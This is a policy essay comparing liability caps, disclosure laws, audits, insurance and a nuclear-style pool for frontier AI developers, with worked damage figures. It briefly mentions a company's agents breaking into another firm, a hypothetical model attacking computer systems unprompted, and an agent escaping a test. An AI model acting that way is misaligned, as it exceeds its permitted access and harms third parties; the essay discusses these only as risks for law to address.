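California already requires large developers to publish safety information, and new laws in New York and Illinois add similar duties. None of these states limits developers' liability in return. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), all three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a report on each new model and a framework describing how they assess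 and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state and protect staff who raise concerns.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

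Only state officials can enforce these duties, apart from the whistleblower protections. A victim would have to sue under ordinary tort law, where a breach could be evidence of carelessness.

The first year under California's law showed that companies will publish without a liability limit. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match all three laws. It is less clear how useful the published frameworks are. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, still treats the right level of detail as an open question. It concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In the break-ins of July 2026, a company took nearly a week to realise that its own agents had broken into another firm. A framework sets out what a company plans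 to do, so it is unlikely to reveal in advance that the company would be this slow to notice.

If developers could get a cap by publishing documents the law already requires, legislators would gain nothing in return. They would have to ask for more, such as unredacted test results, records of near misses, or access to models that a company uses only internally.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a cap could encourage developers to keep thorough safety records. It proposes that a federal body certify developers' practices, and cites the nuclear cap as an example of limited liability leading firms to adopt strict standards voluntarily. But most safety standards were compulsory for American reactor owners, who needed a licence to operate, and the Supreme Court stressed in 1978 that the cap left licensing unchanged. The nuclear cap is therefore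 poor evidence of what a cap would achieve without a strong regulator.

The same article gives a reason to expect developers to keep good records even without a cap. American courts can find a firm careless for ignoring a reasonable precaution, even if its whole industry ignores it. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owners responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A developer already has a better defence if it can prove that it followed a recognised safety standard.

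The advantage of a conditional cap over a fine is that a dishonest developer has much more to lose. Suppose a disaster would do $20 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening this year. A rich developer has hidden a test result, and there is a 30% chance that someone could prove it. California's fine for a violation is at most $1 million, so hiding the result costs at most $300,000 on average. If the developer would also lose a $1 billion cap, hiding it costs a further $57 million on average (1% × 30% × $19 billion).

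But the cap also reduces what both honest and dishonest developers owe. If a developer would otherwise be liable for the whole disaster, it would owe an average of $200 million a year without the cap. With the cap, an honest developer would owe an average of $10 million a year, and a dishonest one would owe $67 million, about a third of the uncapped amount.

Legislators could also encourage disclosure by restricting its use in court. Congress did this for air crashes by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, while leaving victims free to prove their case with other evidence. A similar rule for AI incident reports would make some claims harder to win but, unlike a cap, would not limit what a successful claimant receives.

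Developers may not be asking for a general cap. In June 2026, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law that would keep developers liable for severe harms, with no "blanket safe harbor". That wording leaves room for a narrower safe harbor.

### Could anyone check it?

The Illinois audits are the most ambitious of the three states' attempts to verify what developers publish. From 2028, an independent auditor will examine each large developer's risks and precautions every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days and give state officials the report if they ask.

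An auditor can catch a company that breaks its own promises. If a company promises in its framework to test whether each model could help someone make a nerve agent, an auditor can find out whether it ran the test. The auditor will find it much harder to judge whether the test was good enough, or whether the company should have been testing for something else.

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a related criticism of OpenAI's federal proposal, which builds on the three state laws. The proposal's yearly audits would check whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Khan suggests a fixed list of what the report must contain, a confidential unredacted copy for a regulator, and someone with the power to rule on disputed redactions. Those additions would make it much harder for a company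 to satisfy a disclosure condition with a selective report.

They would not settle whether the precautions were adequate. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a developer could lose control of a model, or how close AI is to improving itself. Even the methods for judging a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons are unsettled. Khan also warns Congress not to displace state laws before federal evaluators are ready to replace them. A cap would create the same timing problem, because developers would be protected as soon as the law took effect, while the methods for checking their precautions might take years to develop.

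Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough that government staff could assess them all directly, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors. Anthropic has proposed going further and letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. A legislature could make the cap depend on passing such a test instead of publishing a document, but officials would still need to know what to test for.

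American securities law already encourages companies to disclose safety information to investors through the threat of liability, rather than a cap on it. A company is liable to investors for important misstatements and omissions in a prospectus. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its planned stock market listing warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that safeguards might fail, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

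The result is not very informative about safety, though. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that it plays down the danger and that such documents are mostly repetitive boilerplate. Fear of lawsuits can lead to the kind of over-reporting that Chief Justice Rehnquist predicted in *Buckman*.

### Can anyone insure the loss?

A cap set at the amount of a firm's insurance, like the one in the SAFETY Act, protects victims only if the firm can buy a useful amount of coverage. In 2026 insurers were making such coverage harder to buy.

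Most American businesses have a general liability policy, which pays if they injure someone or damage property. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from these policies. One removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the broad definition, which covers any trained system that can create "content or responses", including computer code. The insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against company directors.

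Insurers do not have to use these clauses, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expected many to do so because the industry relies heavily on Verisk's wording. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies.

Insurers still provide plenty of cover for AI risks, though often unintentionally. Most insurers' policies did not mention AI in September 2026, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a divided market in which the omission could lead to disputes over claims. Cyber and property policies may still pay for some losses. EconoFact points out that an exclusion can also be hard to apply, because an insurer may be unable to prove that a hacker used AI. A lawyer quoted by Carrier Management (2026) thought some insurers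 would cover AI for an extra premium.

These exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI, but they also matter to anyone who can't recover their full losses from the developer because its liability is limited. If the RISE Act left the victims of a bridge collapse with a claim only against the engineer, an exclusion in the engineer's insurance policy could mean they recover almost nothing.

Developers have little cover compared with what they might owe. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, an insurance broker. The amount was disputed, but the highest figure was $300 million, or 1.5% of a $20 billion loss. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that the whole insurance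 industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic's insurance had already fallen short of covering a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has promised to reimburse some other parties for certain losses without limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

A cap on liability might not persuade insurers to offer more cover, because an ordinary policy already sets the maximum loss that supporters of caps have long said insurers need. An insurer that sells $300 million of cover can lose no more than $300 million on that policy, whether the developer owes $1 billion or $100 billion. According to EconoFact, insurers are cautious because they have little reliable data on AI accidents and fear that the costs could be very high.

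A cap on what one developer owes would not produce the missing data or stop a single faulty model from causing claims under thousands of customers' policies at once. Directing every claim to the developer's policy would help more with the second problem, because insurers could then see how much they stood to lose from one model. The government might also have to help create a market. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for policy changes to do so, mainly to help businesses adopt AI.

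### When do insurers make firms safer?

If insurers did cover developers, they might also do the checking that regulators find difficult. Trout, whose nuclear-inspired proposal would combine a high cap with compulsory insurance, examines when this works in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). (Trout is now at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research.)

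Insurance gives a firm less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for accidents, and this effect grows with the amount of cover. But an insurer can also charge careless firms more, inspect them, make them bear part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. Some insurers have paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. Others have undercharged to win customers, or encouraged firms to comply only on paper and hide information. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages.

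Trout finds the most room for improvement where other pressures on a firm are weakest. A company whose product often hurts its customers loses sales, so it has a reason to fix the product even without an insurer. It has much less commercial reason to prevent a rare catastrophe that would harm strangers. Trout argues that competition makes this worse for AI. Developers are racing for market share, the first to pay for safety research shares the benefit with its rivals, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

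Trout concludes that insurers would use that room only if the government required cover for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The ideal seller would be a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers. It would have no competitors to undercut, and it could spread the cost of inspections and research over all its members. The law would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, since that insurer would have little reason to challenge its owner.

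A mutual could solve part of the disclosure problem. Each developer could show the mutual's inspectors test results that it would never publish, and could lose its cover if it refused. But the inspectors would still lack agreed ways to measure the largest risks. The mutual's members might also prefer lenient inspections if they thought the losses from any disaster would exceed their cover and the public would bear the rest.

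### A nuclear pool with five members

Five AI developers would each have to pay $3 billion to match the roughly $15 billion in the nuclear pool's second layer. Each developer's share would be 19 times the $158 million that owners owe for each reactor.

The sum is large, but the richest developers could afford it. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, so $3 billion would take about 2% of it. A bigger problem is that there would be so few members. If one of five developers failed to pay, the other four would each owe another $750 million, whereas if the owner of one reactor failed to pay, the others could cover the shortfall with less than $2 million more per reactor. The developers might have to raise the money just after a disaster had scared customers and investors away from the whole industry.

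A small pool also has an advantage, because the developer that causes the disaster pays a fifth of the second layer instead of about a hundredth. Each developer also has a strong reason to watch its rivals. If each of the five has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster in a year, each expects to pay $15 million a year for its own disasters and $60 million for the others'. Reactor owners in a similar position supported a private safety body that inspected its members. AI developers compete far more directly than reactor owners, and might resist letting a rival's engineers see an unreleased model.

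Membership in the pool would be hard to define. Regulators can count reactors, which stay in one place, but an AI developer may be in another country or may publish a model that anyone can download and alter. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a downloadable American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may be liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The pool would pay nothing to victims of a non-member's model unless members agreed to cover accidents that none of them had caused.

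Tran also asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private company's risks when the public benefit is less clear than for vaccination or renewable energy. Supporters of a state backstop could reply that much of a model's value goes to people other than its developer. That may be right, but it supports an open subsidy equally well, and legislators could see the cost of a subsidy before a disaster.

Lawmakers who copied the nuclear scheme would also have to decide how to handle misuse. Kierans and colleagues observe that nuclear operators remain liable if outsiders cause harm because the plant's security was inadequate. Under the same rule for AI, the pool would pay when a criminal caused harm by exploiting a model's weak safeguards. Ball's proposal would bar those claims.

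### Punishing small accidents to prevent large ones

A fund of $15 billion or $200 billion is of little use in a catastrophe that does trillions of dollars of harm or leaves nobody to sue. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. Because a developer would never pay for such a disaster after it happened, Weil proposes charging the developer punitive damages when an earlier, smaller accident reveals the same danger.

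For example, suppose a model has a 1% chance this year of causing a $200 million accident and, for the same underlying reason, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The possible catastrophe adds $100 million to the expected harm, but the developer could pay for almost none of the damage if it happened. Under Weil's approach, a court that heard the $200 million case would add $10 billion of punitive damages. A 1% chance of paying $10 billion is an expected cost of $100 million for the year, so the developer would have a reason to spend that much on preventing both events.

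Weil would also make developers strictly liable, because current law usually requires victims to prove carelessness. In the post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil calls these proposals controversial, but attributes most of the opposition to people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that the proposals could become law.

Another objection is that the Supreme Court's guideline of about nine times compensation would limit the award in the example to $1.8 billion, less than a fifth of what Weil's method requires. A court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance were one in a million, the right award would be $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and nobody could show which estimate was correct.

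A company that fears enormous punitive damages after a small accident might also focus on preventing small accidents while leaving the larger danger untouched, and the public would then lose its early warnings. Weil accepts that this could happen, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the risk of the catastrophe. If an AI agent escaped from a test and damaged a company's computers, better containment would help against both, so punitive damages would make sense. If a chatbot recommended the wrong dose of a drug, they would not, because more accurate medical answers would do nothing to contain an agent. Most real cases would lie somewhere between these two, and experts for each side would disagree about them.

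Other lawyers put less faith in lawsuits. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

Trout's plan would pay victims more than unlimited liability does, despite its cap, entirely because it makes insurance compulsory. The cap does not reduce what victims receive as long as it stays above what the developer could pay. Its purpose is to make the insurance requirement acceptable to developers and insurers.

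Weil also supports compulsory insurance. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version of his plan in which the required coverage rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A cap that covers punitive damages would conflict with Weil's plan. If a developer's total liability for an accident were limited to $1 billion, the $10 billion punitive award in the example would fall to at most $800 million, after $200 million of compensation. A legislature could avoid this by capping only compensation for very large disasters, but developers would then be much less certain about what they might owe.

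### One disaster under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer releases a model that later attacks computer systems without anyone directing it and does $20 billion of property damage to third parties. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- The developer was careless but not reckless, and victims can prove it.
- The law recognises the whole $20 billion as a loss that victims can claim, and legal costs are zero.
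- The developer published everything that SB 3444, the failed Illinois bill, required.
- Under the third set of rules, the developer's liability stops at $1 billion, and it must carry that much insurance.
- The pool consists of $500 million of insurance and $3 billion from each of five developers, and liability stops at that total of $15.5 billion. Everyone pays in full.

| Rules | Victims receive if the developer can pay $5 billion | Victims receive if it can pay $100 billion | What the developer itself would pay |
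|---|---|---|---|
| No statute | $5 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion or $20 billion |
| SB 3444's terms | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Limit at $1 billion of insurance | $1 billion | $1 billion | Only its premiums |
| Nuclear-style pool | $15.5 billion | $15.5 billion | $3 billion and its premiums |

The last column shows what the developer had at stake before the disaster, and so how much it might have spent on preventing one. For example, a precaution might cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5% without changing whether the developer would be liable if it happened. With no statute, that precaution would be worth $100 million a year to the rich developer and $25 million to the poorer one. Under SB 3444's terms it would be worth nothing. With the $1 billion limit it would save $5 million a year in premiums, but only if the insurer noticed the improvement. In the pool it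 would be worth $17.5 million a year.

The pool therefore triples what the poorer developer's victims receive but gives that developer somewhat less reason to be careful. A $20 million precaution that would be worth buying with no statute would not be worth buying in the pool, unless the other members insisted on it. The rich developer's incentive falls much more, and its victims receive $4.5 billion less.

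On these figures, victims are better off with the pool whenever the developer could pay less than $15.5 billion. They may be better off even if it could pay more, because an AI pool could prevent developers from arguing that they took reasonable care, as the nuclear scheme does with owners. If victims of the rich developer had only a 60% chance of proving carelessness, they would recover $12 billion on average with no statute and $15.5 billion from the pool. The two amounts would be equal if the chance were about 78%.

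It is also hard to tell how much a rich developer could pay after a disaster. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover a $20 billion judgment more than six times, but the company has also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's count. If a disaster ruined the business and its suppliers claimed the whole $800 billion, splitting the $131 billion in proportion to all claims would give victims about $3.2 billion of their $20 billion. That is an extreme case, because suppliers could sell the computing to someone else. If they recovered nine-tenths of its value, the claims would total $100 billion and victims would be paid in full. Even when the developer is very rich, victims' compensation may therefore depend on how much other AI firms will pay for spare computing in the months after an AI disaster.

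A disclosure condition could leave victims with less money if breaking it also lets insurers refuse to pay. Suppose the $5 billion developer hides a test result and loses the law's protection. If the insurer and the other pool members can then refuse to pay, victims receive $5 billion from the developer instead of $15.5 billion from the pool, so they bear most of the penalty for its lie. Insurers often refuse to pay when a customer has broken the terms of a policy, and Trout counts this among the ways they keep customers careful. A legislature could instead require the pool to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer. The developer would also owe victims whatever the pool had not covered.
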